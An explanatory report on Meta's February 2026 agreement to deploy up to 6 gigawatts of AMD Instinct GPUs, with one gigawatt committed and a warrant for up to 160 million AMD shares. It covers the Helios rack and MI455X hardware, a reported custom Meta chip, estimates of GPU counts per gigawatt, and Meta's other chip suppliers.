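# Meta's 6-gigawatt AMD GPU agreement and share warrant of February 2026

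## What did Meta and AMD agree on February 24, 2026?

On February 24, 2026, Meta Platforms and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) announced an agreement for Meta to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs, which are designed for artificial intelligence, over about five years. As part of the agreement, AMD issued Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price before a set date. The warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, and Meta earns it in portions as it buys GPUs and as AMD's share price rises. The companies had signed the warrant and the purchase terms on February 23. *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026) reports that the first of AMD's systems were running at Meta by late October.

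Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops its own AI models and builds very large data centres. It uses its computing capacity for model training, content recommendation, advertising and Muse, a personal assistant it launched in September 2026, among other things (孙, 2026, *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试*). AMD designs processors and relies on other companies to manufacture them. Its data-centre products brought in $6.7 billion of its $11.5 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, about double what they had brought in a year earlier (AMD, 2026). AMD is trying to catch up in AI chips with Nvidia, which also supplies Meta. Only days before the AMD agreement, Meta had announced a long-term partnership covering millions of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2026, *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to 100 billion*).

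A GPU (graphics processing unit) does many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic in AI models. A CPU (central processing unit) is a general-purpose processor that runs a server's other software and sends work to the GPUs. AMD sells its server CPUs under the name EPYC. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and it is the use Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, mentioned when he welcomed the deal. A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers. In Helios, AMD's newest system, a rack's GPUs, CPUs and networking work together as one machine.

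AMD's press release (AMD, 2026) described a "multi-year, multi-generation" partnership, so the 6 gigawatts include chips that AMD has yet to release as well as current ones. Shipments for the first gigawatt were to begin in the second half of 2026, in Helios racks, with a version of AMD's MI450 GPU customised for Meta. No starting date or product has been published for the rest. On a conference call for investors that morning (AMD, 2026), AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, spoke of "6 gigawatts over five years", an average of 1.2 gigawatts a year. It is unclear when the five years start. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) says they begin in the second half of 2026, which would put the last purchases some months after the warrant expires on February 23, 2031.

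The deal also covers CPUs. Meta is to be a lead customer for AMD's sixth-generation EPYC processors, codenamed Venice, and for a later EPYC processor codenamed Verano. AMD did not specify a quantity for either. Only Instinct GPUs, not CPUs, count towards the 6 gigawatts and the warrant.

### Why the order is in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts. It is an unusual unit for a purchase because it measures the electricity that equipment draws and leaves open how many chips the customer gets. Neither company explained the choice in its announcement, but they probably used gigawatts because electrical power is among the first things a builder of data centres has to secure, and it limits how much equipment a site can run. Meta's building plans use the same unit, and 孙 reports that the company has four computing clusters under construction, each of more than 1 gigawatt. Su told investors that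 AMD was planning deliveries closely with Meta around the particular data centres that would house them, and a figure in gigawatts is more useful for that planning than a count of chips.

The length of the agreement probably matters as much. A contract for gigawatts can cover successive generations of chips without the companies having to renegotiate the total, whereas a contract for a set number of MI450s would be of little use in 2029, when AMD will be selling a different chip with a different price and power draw. AMD had already used the unit in October 2025, when it announced a 6-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI, and its finance chief, Jean Hu, gave investors her revenue guidance for the Meta deal per gigawatt.

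The gigawatt is a convenient but imprecise unit for the deal. Electricity entering a data centre goes to the GPUs, to the CPUs, memory and network switches in the same racks, and to cooling and power conversion outside the racks. "Six gigawatts of GPUs" might therefore refer to the chips alone, to complete racks, or to the entire site, and the published descriptions differ. AMD and Meta both wrote of gigawatts "of AMD Instinct GPUs", which taken literally counts only the chips. Bloomberg Government wrote of "data center gear" and included computers as well as chips. Jander (2026), in an article for the research firm Futuriom, called it "AI capacity", which could refer to any of the three.

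The contract presumably defines how a gigawatt is counted, but that part is not public. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), its notice of the deal to the US securities regulator, uses the phrase "gigawatt equivalent" without defining it. The word "equivalent" suggests a conversion rule, under which an agreed number of GPUs counts as a gigawatt regardless of how much power they actually draw. That would be a sensible way to draft such a contract, but it is a guess. AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2026) gives any term it does not define the meaning used in the underlying purchase agreement, which AMD did not attach to the filing. AMD also redacted the entire schedule of purchase milestones.

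The gap between these readings can be large. If cooling and power conversion added 20% to what the racks draw (a round number chosen for illustration), 6 gigawatts of racks would need 7.2 gigawatts of site power. A 6-gigawatt site would have room for only 5 gigawatts of racks, a sixth less hardware. Outsiders cannot see which definition the agreement uses, so every estimate of how many chips Meta is buying, or what it will pay, has to assume one.

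### What Meta had already bought from AMD

The February deal was the eighth amendment to a Master Purchase Agreement that the two companies had signed on May 23, 2023. A master agreement sets the general terms once, so that the parties can add particular orders later. Su told investors that, by the time of the announcement, Meta had deployed millions of EPYC CPUs, which ran most of the core services in its data centres, and "hundreds of megawatts" of GPUs from the MI300 and MI350 series, the Instinct generations before the MI450. Meta uses Instinct GPUs in production for training and for the ranking and recommendation systems that choose what its users see, according to *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026).

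Su's figure of hundreds of megawatts is less than one gigawatt. If that figure and the new contract measure power in roughly the same way, the first gigawatt alone exceeds all the Instinct hardware that Meta had already installed by February 2026, and the full six gigawatts would be at least six times as much.

Meta also helped shape the products. Su called it an early "definition customer" for the MI450 series, meaning that AMD consulted it while the design was still open. The companies describe the origin of the Helios rack slightly differently. Meta (2026) called it a rack that "we developed and announced" in collaboration with AMD, while AMD's press release credited both companies, working through the Open Compute Project, a body in which firms share designs for data-centre hardware. The clearest account of who did what is in AMD's results for the third quarter of 2025. AMD (2025) presented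 Helios as its own design and added that it supports Open Rack Wide, a specification that Meta had introduced at the Open Compute Project. On this account, Meta supplied the standard for the rack and AMD supplied the computing system that goes into it.

### How much of it is binding

AMD called the agreement "definitive", meaning that it was a signed contract rather than a letter of intent. The stated quantity is "up to" 6 gigawatts, which is a maximum and does not oblige Meta to buy that much. Someone who read only the press release could fairly conclude that Meta had not promised to buy any specific amount.

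AMD disclosed in a securities filing that Meta "agreed to a binding commitment" to purchase the first gigawatt equivalent of certain Instinct GPUs. This minimum purchase is a sixth of the headline figure. Meta may buy the chips itself, through affiliates, or through authorised third parties, so another firm may be the formal buyer of some of them. Su confirmed on the call that "the first gigawatt is committed."

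AMD disclosed no obligation covering the other five gigawatts. The filing mentions them only as a condition of the warrant, since Meta can collect all 160 million shares only if its purchases reach six gigawatts. This gives Meta a reason to keep buying, but under the published terms it could stop after the first gigawatt, give up the shares tied to later purchases, and owe AMD nothing further.

During the call, Evercore ISI analyst Mark Lipacis asked Su how firm the orders were, whether Meta could opt out, and whether the contract had a "take or pay" element, meaning that the buyer pays for an agreed quantity even if it declines delivery. Su answered that the agreement ran for five years and 6 gigawatts, that the first gigawatt was committed, and that AMD had "very good near-term visibility". She then turned to the custom chip and later generations, without saying whether Meta could opt out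 or had to take or pay. The omission may not mean much, because a chief executive may have good commercial reasons to keep contract clauses out of an investor call. But her answer confirmed a firm commitment only for the first gigawatt.

AMD has not always described the 6 gigawatts as a maximum. The headline of the press release has the partners deploying "6 Gigawatts", and Su said on the call that Meta "is expected to deploy" that amount. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) referred to "plans to deploy up to 6 gigawatts", and in its report for the following quarter AMD wrote that Meta "intends to deploy up to 6 gigawatts". The later wording is more accurate. Even in the original press release, AMD listed the deployment of the six gigawatts and its timing among its forward-looking statements, which are predictions that companies warn investors may not come true.

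Whether Meta's purchases are planned or obligatory matters to AMD because AMD must commit money to its suppliers well before customers pay. At the end of June 2026, AMD had $30.3 billion of unconditional commitments, $17.4 billion of them due in the rest of that year, mostly for wafers, substrates, components and rented cloud computing. These commitments cover its whole business, and AMD does not disclose how much relates to Meta. But if a customer can stop at one gigawatt, AMD bears the risk on any capacity it reserves for the second.

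AMD published no price for the first gigawatt, the binding part of the agreement, no date by which Meta must have bought it, and no penalty if Meta does not. Su and Hu indicated to investors only that revenue would be in the double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt, and Su declined to be more specific, according to Bloomberg Government. The only consequence of a breach on the public record is that Meta loses every part of the warrant it cannot yet exercise if AMD ends the purchase agreement early for cause, and it is unknown whether Meta would also owe money.

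Meta's accounts do not supply the missing information. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026) puts Meta's non-cancelable contractual commitments at $349.31 billion as of June 30, 2026. That total might well include a firm order for a gigawatt of GPUs, but what Meta owes any one supplier cannot be determined from it.

Meta's own announcement gave less detail than AMD's. It gave the size of the deal as "up to 6GW", said shipments would start in the second half of 2026, and mentioned the joint work on Helios. It also presented the deal as part of Meta's policy of buying from several suppliers while developing its own chips. It did not mention the binding first gigawatt or the warrant. Meta was hardly keeping the warrant secret, since a Meta lawyer had signed it the day before and AMD's press release, which was issued for both companies and named a Meta press officer,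 described it. But anyone who read only Meta's post would have taken the deal for an ordinary supply contract, unaware that Meta could receive up to 160 million AMD shares.

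## What hardware is Meta buying?

The first gigawatt is to consist of Helios racks containing a GPU that AMD is adapting for Meta alone. Neither company has published that chip's specifications, but AMD has published detailed ones for the standard model, the MI455X, launched on July 23, 2026, and for a Helios rack that uses it. These specifications are the best available guide to Meta's order, but they may be a poor guide in places, because a July report describes Meta's version as about half the size.

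### A GPU made of chiplets

AMD builds each Instinct GPU from several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, joined in a single package. In the MI455X, eight chiplets do the calculations. According to Tom's Hardware, they sit on two larger base chiplets, four on each, and each base connects to the other base, to six stacks of memory, and to two more chiplets that handle input and output. The complete GPU has 320 billion transistors.

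Su told investors on the February call that AMD had "all the building block pieces" and could configure them to give different performance. Hu described Meta's chip as "just another variant of MI450" and said that it needed no additional tape-out and that the extra operating expense was minimal. A tape-out is the step at which a chip designer sends the finished layout to the factory, which then makes the masks that print the circuits. It is very expensive for the most advanced manufacturing processes, and an error found afterwards can delay a chip by months. Without a tape-out of its own, Meta's GPU presumably uses silicon that AMD had already designed for the MI450 series, in a different quantity or with different memory.

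Barclays analyst Tom O'Malley asked on the call what "custom" meant here. Su answered that AMD and Meta had first identified which of Meta's future workloads mattered most and would have the highest volume, then worked out an arrangement of chiplets to suit them. The changes also extend to the circuit board and the system around it.

Su distinguished AMD's semi-custom chip from a "full ASIC", an application-specific integrated circuit, which engineers design from the start for a narrow set of tasks. An ASIC can leave out everything those tasks do not need, so it can be cheaper to run. But the customer has to pay for a whole design, wait for it, and risk its AI models changing too much before the chip arrives. Su said a full ASIC usually takes "a lot more time", and Meta has had delays and cancellations in its own chip programme. With the semi-custom chip, Meta gets a programmable GPU sooner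 and shares most of the development cost with AMD's other customers, but it can choose only among arrangements that AMD's existing pieces allow.

### What is known about Meta's version

The compute chiplet count, memory capacity, memory speed and power draw of Meta's GPU are not public. When AMD described its work with Meta in July 2026, it mentioned a "custom Instinct MI450-based GPU" and gave no figures.

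Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) give the most detailed account in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They report that Meta's chip has half the compute silicon of the full MI450 and half as many memory stacks, each 8 layers high instead of 12. The full chip has 432 gigabytes (GB) of memory in 12 stacks, which is 36 GB a stack or 3 GB a layer, so Meta's six shorter stacks would hold 144 GB, a third of the standard amount. Shilov (2026), in *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*, gives the same total and suggests that the change could cut costs sharply but make the chip less versatile.

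This design would fit what AMD has said. The MI455X has two matching halves, each with one base chiplet, four compute chiplets and six memory stacks. The reported chip looks like one of those halves with shorter stacks, and AMD could plausibly make it without a new tape-out.

According to Ma and colleagues, Meta's infrastructure teams chose the smaller chip for recommendation systems, which keep very large tables of numbers representing users, advertisements and content. Looking up entries takes many small, scattered reads, and CPUs handle much of that work using their ordinary memory. A standard Helios rack has one CPU for every four GPUs. If Meta keeps that ratio but uses GPUs half the size, each CPU will serve the equivalent of only two full GPUs.

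Ma and colleagues think this is a serious mistake. They argue that the smaller chip would suit generative AI badly and that TBD Lab, a group within Meta, would much rather have Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. They expect the decision to severely reduce AMD's sales to Meta. They compare it to Meta's order, for an earlier Nvidia generation, of a special rack with one GPU per CPU instead of the usual two, which was also meant for recommendation systems. They calculate that this rack cost 14% more to own and run than the standard version, and Meta went back to the standard version for the next generation.

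Their report deserves some weight but is not settled fact. The article openly urges Meta and AMD to change course, and its phrase "if the half MI450 design is chosen" suggests that the decision might still have been open in July. The analyst Jon Peddie expected a different use for the hardware. In February he told Tom's Hardware, for its *Inside Meta and AMD's $100 billion deal*, that AMD's chips would probably handle live AI traffic such as sticker generation and image editing. Su's reference to Meta's highest-volume workloads fits recommendation at least as well, and Meta already uses Instinct GPUs for recommendation. Zuckerberg's remark that the hardware was for inference fits either use, because choosing what to show a user is also a form of inference.

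The name "MI450X" can refer to two different chips. Ma and colleagues use it for the full-size chip, but in November 2026 AMD launched a different product under that name. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, describes this product as a cheaper standard GPU with 288 GB of memory in eight stacks and the same core compute as the MI455X. It is not Meta's chip. It has the same total memory bandwidth as the MI455X despite having four fewer stacks, so stack speed can vary, and the bandwidth of Meta's version can't be worked out from the number of stacks alone.

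### From the chip to the rack

These GPUs use HBM4, the fourth generation of high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked vertically right beside the processor. In the MI455X, it can deliver 23.3 terabytes (TB) a second, according to AMD's white paper. The previous model, the MI355X, had 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 8 TB a second. ServeTheHome notes that AMD raised the MI455X's bandwidth by about a fifth over its original plan, which is why some older AMD pages still list 19.6 TB a second.

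A Helios rack connects 72 of these GPUs, with a total of about 31 TB of memory and 1.67 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). AMD puts the rack's peak speed at 2.9 exaflops, or 2.9 billion billion calculations a second, using four-bit numbers. Real programs run below that peak, and many need more precise numbers, for which the peak is lower.

Seventy-two GPUs are useful as one machine only if they can exchange data quickly. Each MI455X has 36 links to the others in its rack, and each link carries 400 gigabits a second in each direction. That makes 1.8 TB a second each way, which AMD advertises as a combined 3.6 TB a second. In the previous generation, only eight GPUs could work together this closely, and each had 1.07 TB a second. The new links run through switches in the rack, and *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) reports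 that data from any GPU can reach any other in a single hop.

AMD runs its link protocol, UALink, over Ethernet, the standard technology for computer networks. Before the launch, Shilov (2026) warned in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that Ethernet's drawbacks could limit performance. AMD responds in the white paper that its interface handles only short-distance memory transfers between GPUs and can therefore be much simpler than a normal Ethernet card. Settling this dispute would require measuring how long the GPUs wait for each other when they run a large model, which peak figures don't show.

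Connections between racks are slower. Each GPU can use up to three network cards of 800 gigabits a second, which together provide 600 GB a second counting both directions, a sixth of the GPU's bandwidth inside the rack. Operators therefore have good reason to keep a model within a single rack if it fits.

The rack follows Meta's Open Rack Wide standard. It is 120 centimetres wide, twice the width of the Open Compute Project's previous standard, which leaves space for wider trays, heavier power supplies and liquid cooling. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* lists 18 compute trays, each with one CPU and four GPUs, and 6 switch trays. The cooling system needs a liquid flow of 385 litres a minute and must remove up to 245 kilowatts of heat.

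AMD calls Helios a "reference design", a blueprint that manufacturers use to build their own racks, and does not sell it as a finished product. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the price at $5 million to $5.5 million per rack. Large customers can modify the design. In October 2025, Meta exhibited its own version with different power and networking arrangements, according to TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree?*. Meta's racks may therefore differ from the published design in more than their GPUs.

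### Why memory matters for inference

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPU has to read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory and calculate with them. For a single user, the reading often takes longer than the calculations, so the GPU's arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrives, and more memory bandwidth shortens that wait.

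Memory capacity matters because a model's parameters have to fit in memory, along with intermediate results from every conversation. The GPU stores these results to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, and they take up more space as conversations get longer and the number of users grows.

A hypothetical model with 700 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 350 GB. It fits in one MI455X with 82 GB to spare, but would need two of Nvidia's 288 GB Rubin GPUs or three of the 144 GB GPUs that Ma and colleagues describe. At 23.3 TB a second, the MI455X takes about 15 milliseconds to read the whole model, which limits any one conversation to about 67 tokens a second if the model uses every parameter for each token. The GPU can use the same read to produce tokens for many conversations if it has room for all their stored results, so extra memory capacity can also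 raise total output.

Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces how much data the GPUs read from memory, but the whole model still has to fit there. Operators usually spread such a model over many GPUs, which makes the fast links in the rack important.

A recommendation system puts a different load on the hardware. If its large tables sit mainly in the CPUs' memory, Meta would be paying for expensive HBM that the system hardly uses. A chip with little HBM might then suit that job but still be a bad purchase for a company that later wants to run large language models on the same racks.

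### How Helios compares with Nvidia's rack

Nvidia's rack of the same generation is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera CPUs. The figures below are peak values for the standard products, taken from AMD and a StorageReview comparison, except for two Rubin figures. Rubin's bandwidth is calculated from AMD's claim of a 6% lead, and its memory per rack is 72 times the figure for one GPU.

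| | Helios with MI455X | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory per rack | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 23.3 TB/s | about 22 TB/s |
| Links inside the rack, per GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Network out of the rack, per GPU | 2,400 Gbit/s | 1,600 Gbit/s |
| GPUs per CPU | 4 | 2 |
| Link between CPU and GPU | 256 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

On these numbers, AMD has a large advantage in memory capacity and in networking between racks, and Nvidia is far ahead in the connection between CPU and GPU. The two are equal or nearly equal in memory bandwidth and in the links within a rack. Meta may not get AMD's main advantage, memory capacity, because its version would have 144 GB, half as much as a Rubin.

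Raw computing speed is harder to compare. AMD claims its rack is up to 15% faster than Nvidia's at four-bit precision, but the two companies use different four-bit formats. Amir (2026), in *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute*, accepts a compute lead for AMD's individual GPU but not for its rack.

AMD has since published a measurement. In October 2026 it ran the language model DeepSeek-R1 on the MI455X and recorded 21,333 tokens a second per GPU, which AMD says is up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin. Peddie points out that AMD ran the test itself and did not submit the result to MLPerf, the industry benchmark whose set-up it used. The test also measured total output when all the requests are available at the start, not how quickly each user gets an answer. The result is still better evidence than a peak specification, but it covers only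 the standard chip.

AMD's comparisons also depend on which version of Nvidia's product it chooses. In July it claimed up to 6% more memory bandwidth than Rubin, and by November up to 20%, although the MI455X's bandwidth was 23.3 TB a second both times. AMD must therefore have compared it in November with a slower Nvidia configuration that had about 19.4 TB a second.

### Venice, Verano and the work of CPUs

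CPUs send work to the GPUs and prepare the data for that work. Their workload grows as companies use AI models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. When an agent searches a database, runs a program it has written or calls other software, a CPU usually handles that step. If there are too few CPUs, expensive GPUs sit idle until the CPUs finish.

Venice went on sale as the EPYC 9006 series on the same day as the MI455X. *AMD Announces EPYC 9006 CPUs, Instinct MI400X GPUs, And More* (Killian, 2026) lists versions with 8 to 256 cores, which are units that can each run a program independently. The standard Helios rack uses a 96-core version. According to AMD, Meta was testing Venice machines in its laboratories in July and preparing to deploy them widely. Most of Meta's Venice chips may well go into ordinary servers, since a Helios rack needs only 18 and Meta already runs millions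 of EPYC CPUs.

AMD has said much less about Verano. On the February call, Su described it as a new member of the EPYC family on which AMD had "partnered closely" with Meta, with changes for particular workloads and an emphasis on performance per watt. AMD did not give a core count or a delivery date on the call or in its July account of the partnership. Performance per watt is a priority for a customer that plans its data centres in gigawatts, because any power the CPUs save can be used elsewhere.

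### ROCm

To use this hardware, Meta's engineers need software that turns their programs into instructions for AMD's GPUs. AMD's software, called ROCm, includes compilers, libraries of ready-made mathematical routines, and tools for moving data between GPUs. Nvidia's counterpart, CUDA, is older, and developers have written and tuned a lot of AI code for it. When a company switches from Nvidia to AMD, its code may run slowly at first or need rewriting, even if the AMD chip's rated speed is just as high.

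Meta has some protection from this problem. ROCm supports PyTorch, a framework that Meta created and many AI developers use to write their models. Meta's engineers have also been tuning production software on ROCm since the MI300X, several years before Helios. On the February call, Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research asked whether a custom chip would need custom software. Su replied that "95-plus percent" of the work would carry over to AMD's other GPUs, because the underlying software all uses the MI450 architecture. That is an executive's estimate, but it is credible if Meta's chip consists of standard chiplets. Code that Meta has adjusted for a much smaller memory might carry over less well.

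AI may be weakening Nvidia's software advantage. SemiAnalysis reports that Tom Brown, head of compute at the AI developer Anthropic, used the company's Claude model over a weekend to get Anthropic's inference software working on AMD hardware. Making it as fast as a version that engineers have tuned for years is harder, but the story suggests that moving to AMD now takes less labour than it used to.

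### How many GPUs fit in a gigawatt?

A Helios rack's cooling system must be able to remove 245 kilowatts of heat. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so 245 kilowatts is a reasonable rough estimate of the rack's maximum power draw. That is about 3.4 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the power used by the CPUs, switches and other parts.

Suppose first that a gigawatt means the power of a whole site, and that cooling and power conversion add an assumed 20% to what the racks use, as in the earlier example. Dividing 1,000,000 kilowatts by 1.2 leaves about 833,000 kilowatts for the racks. At 245 kilowatts per rack, that is enough for about 3,400 racks. With 72 GPUs in each, they would hold about 245,000 GPUs, along with about 61,000 Venice CPUs.

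The result moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| What the gigawatt covers | Power per rack | Overhead | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 245 kW | 20% | 3,400 | 245,000 |
| Whole site, less efficient | 245 kW | 40% | 2,900 | 210,000 |
| Whole site, racks below maximum | 200 kW | 20% | 4,200 | 300,000 |
| Racks only | 245 kW | none | 4,100 | 294,000 |
| GPUs only, at 75% of rack power | 245 kW | none | 5,400 | 392,000 |
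| Whole site, half-size GPUs | 150 kW | 20% | 5,600 | 400,000 |

Only the 245-kilowatt rack power comes from a published specification. The other rack powers, the overheads and the 75% share are illustrative. AMD's July description of the deal, "up to 6 gigawatts of infrastructure based on AMD GPUs", is slight evidence for the readings that count more than the chips, but the contract may define the unit differently.

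The last row needs the most careful reading because a higher GPU count could mean less computing capacity. If Meta's GPUs are half the normal size, a gigawatt might hold 400,000 of them, compared with 245,000 standard ones. But they would contain only as much compute silicon as 200,000 standard GPUs. At 144 GB each, they would have about 58 petabytes of memory in total, compared with about 106 petabytes for the 245,000 standard GPUs.

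The later gigawatts will probably use other chips, so multiplying the first row by six, which gives about 1.5 million GPUs, is a poor forecast for the whole agreement. Su said in February that AMD was well into developing the MI500, the next generation, and that she expected each generation to fit Meta's workloads more closely. If the later GPUs each draw more power, as new generations often have, Meta will get fewer per gigawatt, though each should do more work.

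## Why does Meta want AMD chips when it already has other suppliers?

When Meta signed with AMD in February 2026, it had just agreed to buy millions of Nvidia chips and was developing four new generations of its own. Zuckerberg said he wanted AMD's chips for "efficient inference compute" and called the deal an important step "as we diversify our compute". Meta also presented the agreement as part of Meta Compute, its programme to hugely expand its data centres, so it may need more chips than one company can sell it. The evidence for diversification is good. AMD's chips may well be efficient too, but outsiders have little evidence to check that.

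### Inference

Whenever someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta's models rank the posts and choose the ads. Muse adds another kind of request. Meta trains a model once or a few times but runs it for every request, so with billions of users, even a small saving per request is worth a lot of money.

In *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), an article about its in-house chips, Meta argues that chipmakers typically design mainstream GPUs for the most demanding job, the large-scale pre-training of generative models, and that customers then use the same chips for inference, "often less cost-effectively". Since memory speed often limits text generation, a company that runs inference on a training GPU pays for arithmetic capacity it can't use.

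This is a reasonable argument for buying inference hardware, but not for choosing AMD in particular. Instinct chips are mainstream GPUs too, and AMD wrote in July that its work with Meta had moved into training with the MI350 series, including for recommendation and ranking models. The large memory of AMD's standard chip would be a reason to prefer it, but Meta's version reportedly has less.

Jon Peddie told Tom's Hardware in February that AMD would become "a major, if not primary, partner" for specific inference workloads, while Nvidia continued to supply high-end hardware for training. But when Meta (2026) announced its Nvidia partnership, it wrote that the technology would support both training and inference, as well as its core business. If Ma and colleagues are right that Meta chose its custom AMD chip for recommendation, much of the first gigawatt will run the kind of inference Meta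 has done for years, rather than the kind behind an assistant like Muse.

Dina reports that in October, Zuckerberg credited AMD with helping to build "the compute that's running our frontier models". He may have meant CPUs, because AMD said at the time that its EPYC processors supported the computing behind Muse, while Meta was still testing the first Helios racks.

### Is AMD cheaper for inference?

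The usual measure is the cost of a million tokens, which is the hourly cost of a chip divided by the number of tokens, in millions, that it processes in an hour. The hourly cost includes the purchase price, spread over the chip's working life, and running costs such as electricity. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and processes 5,000 tokens a second, or 18 million an hour. A million tokens then cost about 11 cents. On a chip half as fast that cost a third as much an hour, they would cost about 7 cents, so the slower chip can be the better buy.

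AMD's own October test of the MI455X measured tokens per second but not cost. In November, Peddie (2026) wrote in *AMD targets cloud training and inference* that AMD's throughput "supports a competitive case", but that buyers still needed application benchmarks, energy data and prices to work out what the chips would cost to run. Meta knows what it is paying and was testing Helios by July, so it presumably has much of this information. No independent tester appears to have published a cost comparison between the MI450 series and Nvidia's Rubin.

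Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) independently tested another alternative to Nvidia, Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designed for its own services and now also sells and rents out. Their SemiAnalysis article, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, compared Google's Ironwood TPU with Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs. They ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on all three chips, using eight-bit numbers and about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. They then combined the measured speeds with SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a large buyer would pay to own and run each chip.

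When each user received 100 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. At 20 tokens a second per user, which lets a chip serve more people at once, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Its raw output was only about 5% higher, so nearly all the advantage came from its lower estimated cost. Users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin on the TPU, compared with 3.75 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

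Nvidia's chips still beat the Ironwood TPU when they used four-bit numbers, which the TPU can't process natively, and the Nvidia GPUs in the test are older than the Rubin systems that Meta has ordered. SemiAnalysis was also working with Google to optimise the software, so it was not fully independent. Still, the result makes it plausible that Meta could cut its inference costs by using other companies' chips. It is less encouraging for AMD, which now has to compete with Google for that work.

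### Meta's other chips

Meta announced its Nvidia partnership on February 17, 2026, a week before the AMD deal, without giving a quantity. Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026) reported that Meta would deploy "millions" of Nvidia processors over the next few years, and that Meta accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. w.media's *Meta and NVIDIA expand AI infrastructure partnership* (2026) specified millions of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. By the estimates in the previous section, the one gigawatt Meta has committed to buy from AMD would amount to a few hundred thousand GPUs. Nvidia is therefore likely to remain Meta's main outside supplier of AI chips for some time.

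The Nvidia agreement also covers CPUs, where AMD has more to lose. Meta is to use Nvidia's Grace CPUs in separate computers that have no Nvidia GPUs. According to w.media, this is the first large-scale deployment of that kind, and Nvidia's newer Vera CPUs may follow in 2027. AMD has sold Meta millions of server CPUs, so Meta's policy of diversifying brings AMD a new competitor for those sales.

Meta's own chips are called MTIA, for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Meta develops them with the chip company Broadcom and had deployed hundreds of thousands by March 2026, largely to run recommendation and ranking models. By then the MTIA 300 was in production for training those models, and Meta had finished laboratory tests of the MTIA 400, which also handles generative AI. Meta planned to deploy the MTIA 450 at scale in early 2027 and the MTIA 500 later that year, both designed mainly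 to run generative AI models.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) treated the size of the Nvidia order as a reason to doubt Meta's in-house hardware. In March, Meta (2026) described its custom chips as "at the center of our AI infrastructure strategy". If the MTIA 450 and 500 arrive on time and work well, they will take on generative inference while Meta is deciding how much more to buy from AMD. If they are late, Meta can order more AMD GPUs. Meta has had chips delayed and cancelled before, so keeping this option is a sensible precaution, and with only one gigawatt committed, Meta can decide on the rest later.

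Google became a supplier later in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported on October 22 that TPUs were serving AI models in production at Meta. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that at the start of December Meta was close to a five-year lease of about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, a computing company backed by Blackstone and Google's parent, Alphabet. It also reported a separate deal for capacity from Google Cloud. Each deal could be worth tens of billions of dollars, but neither was final. If the Crux and AMD deals measure power the same way, the Crux lease would equal more than a third of AMD's committed gigawatt.

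| Supplier | Chips | Published quantity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | Millions | Over several years from 2026 |
| Nvidia | Grace CPUs, possibly Vera | No figure from Meta | Vera possible in 2027 |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | Up to 6 GW, with 1 GW committed | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 |
| AMD | EPYC CPUs | Millions already deployed | Venice in preparation |
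| Google | TPUs leased from Crux AI | About 375 MW | Five years, not final in early December 2026 |
| Google | Google Cloud capacity | Possibly tens of billions of dollars | Not final in early December 2026 |
| Meta | MTIA | Hundreds of thousands deployed | New generations in 2026 and 2027 |

### What another supplier gives Meta

Meta is a large customer for Nvidia, but it has limited power over Nvidia's prices. According to ABI Research, a technology research firm, Nvidia can sell every chip it produces, so a customer can't win lower prices by threatening to buy less unless it has a working alternative. Having AMD racks in production, and software that runs on them, makes the threat believable. It is not public whether Nvidia has charged Meta less as a result, and the only visible concession is the warrant from AMD.

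Meta can put the same pressure on AMD. When it decides whether to order a second gigawatt, it can compare AMD's offer with Nvidia's and Google's, and with the cost of making more MTIA chips. Alternatives like AMD were scarcer in February than they were by December.

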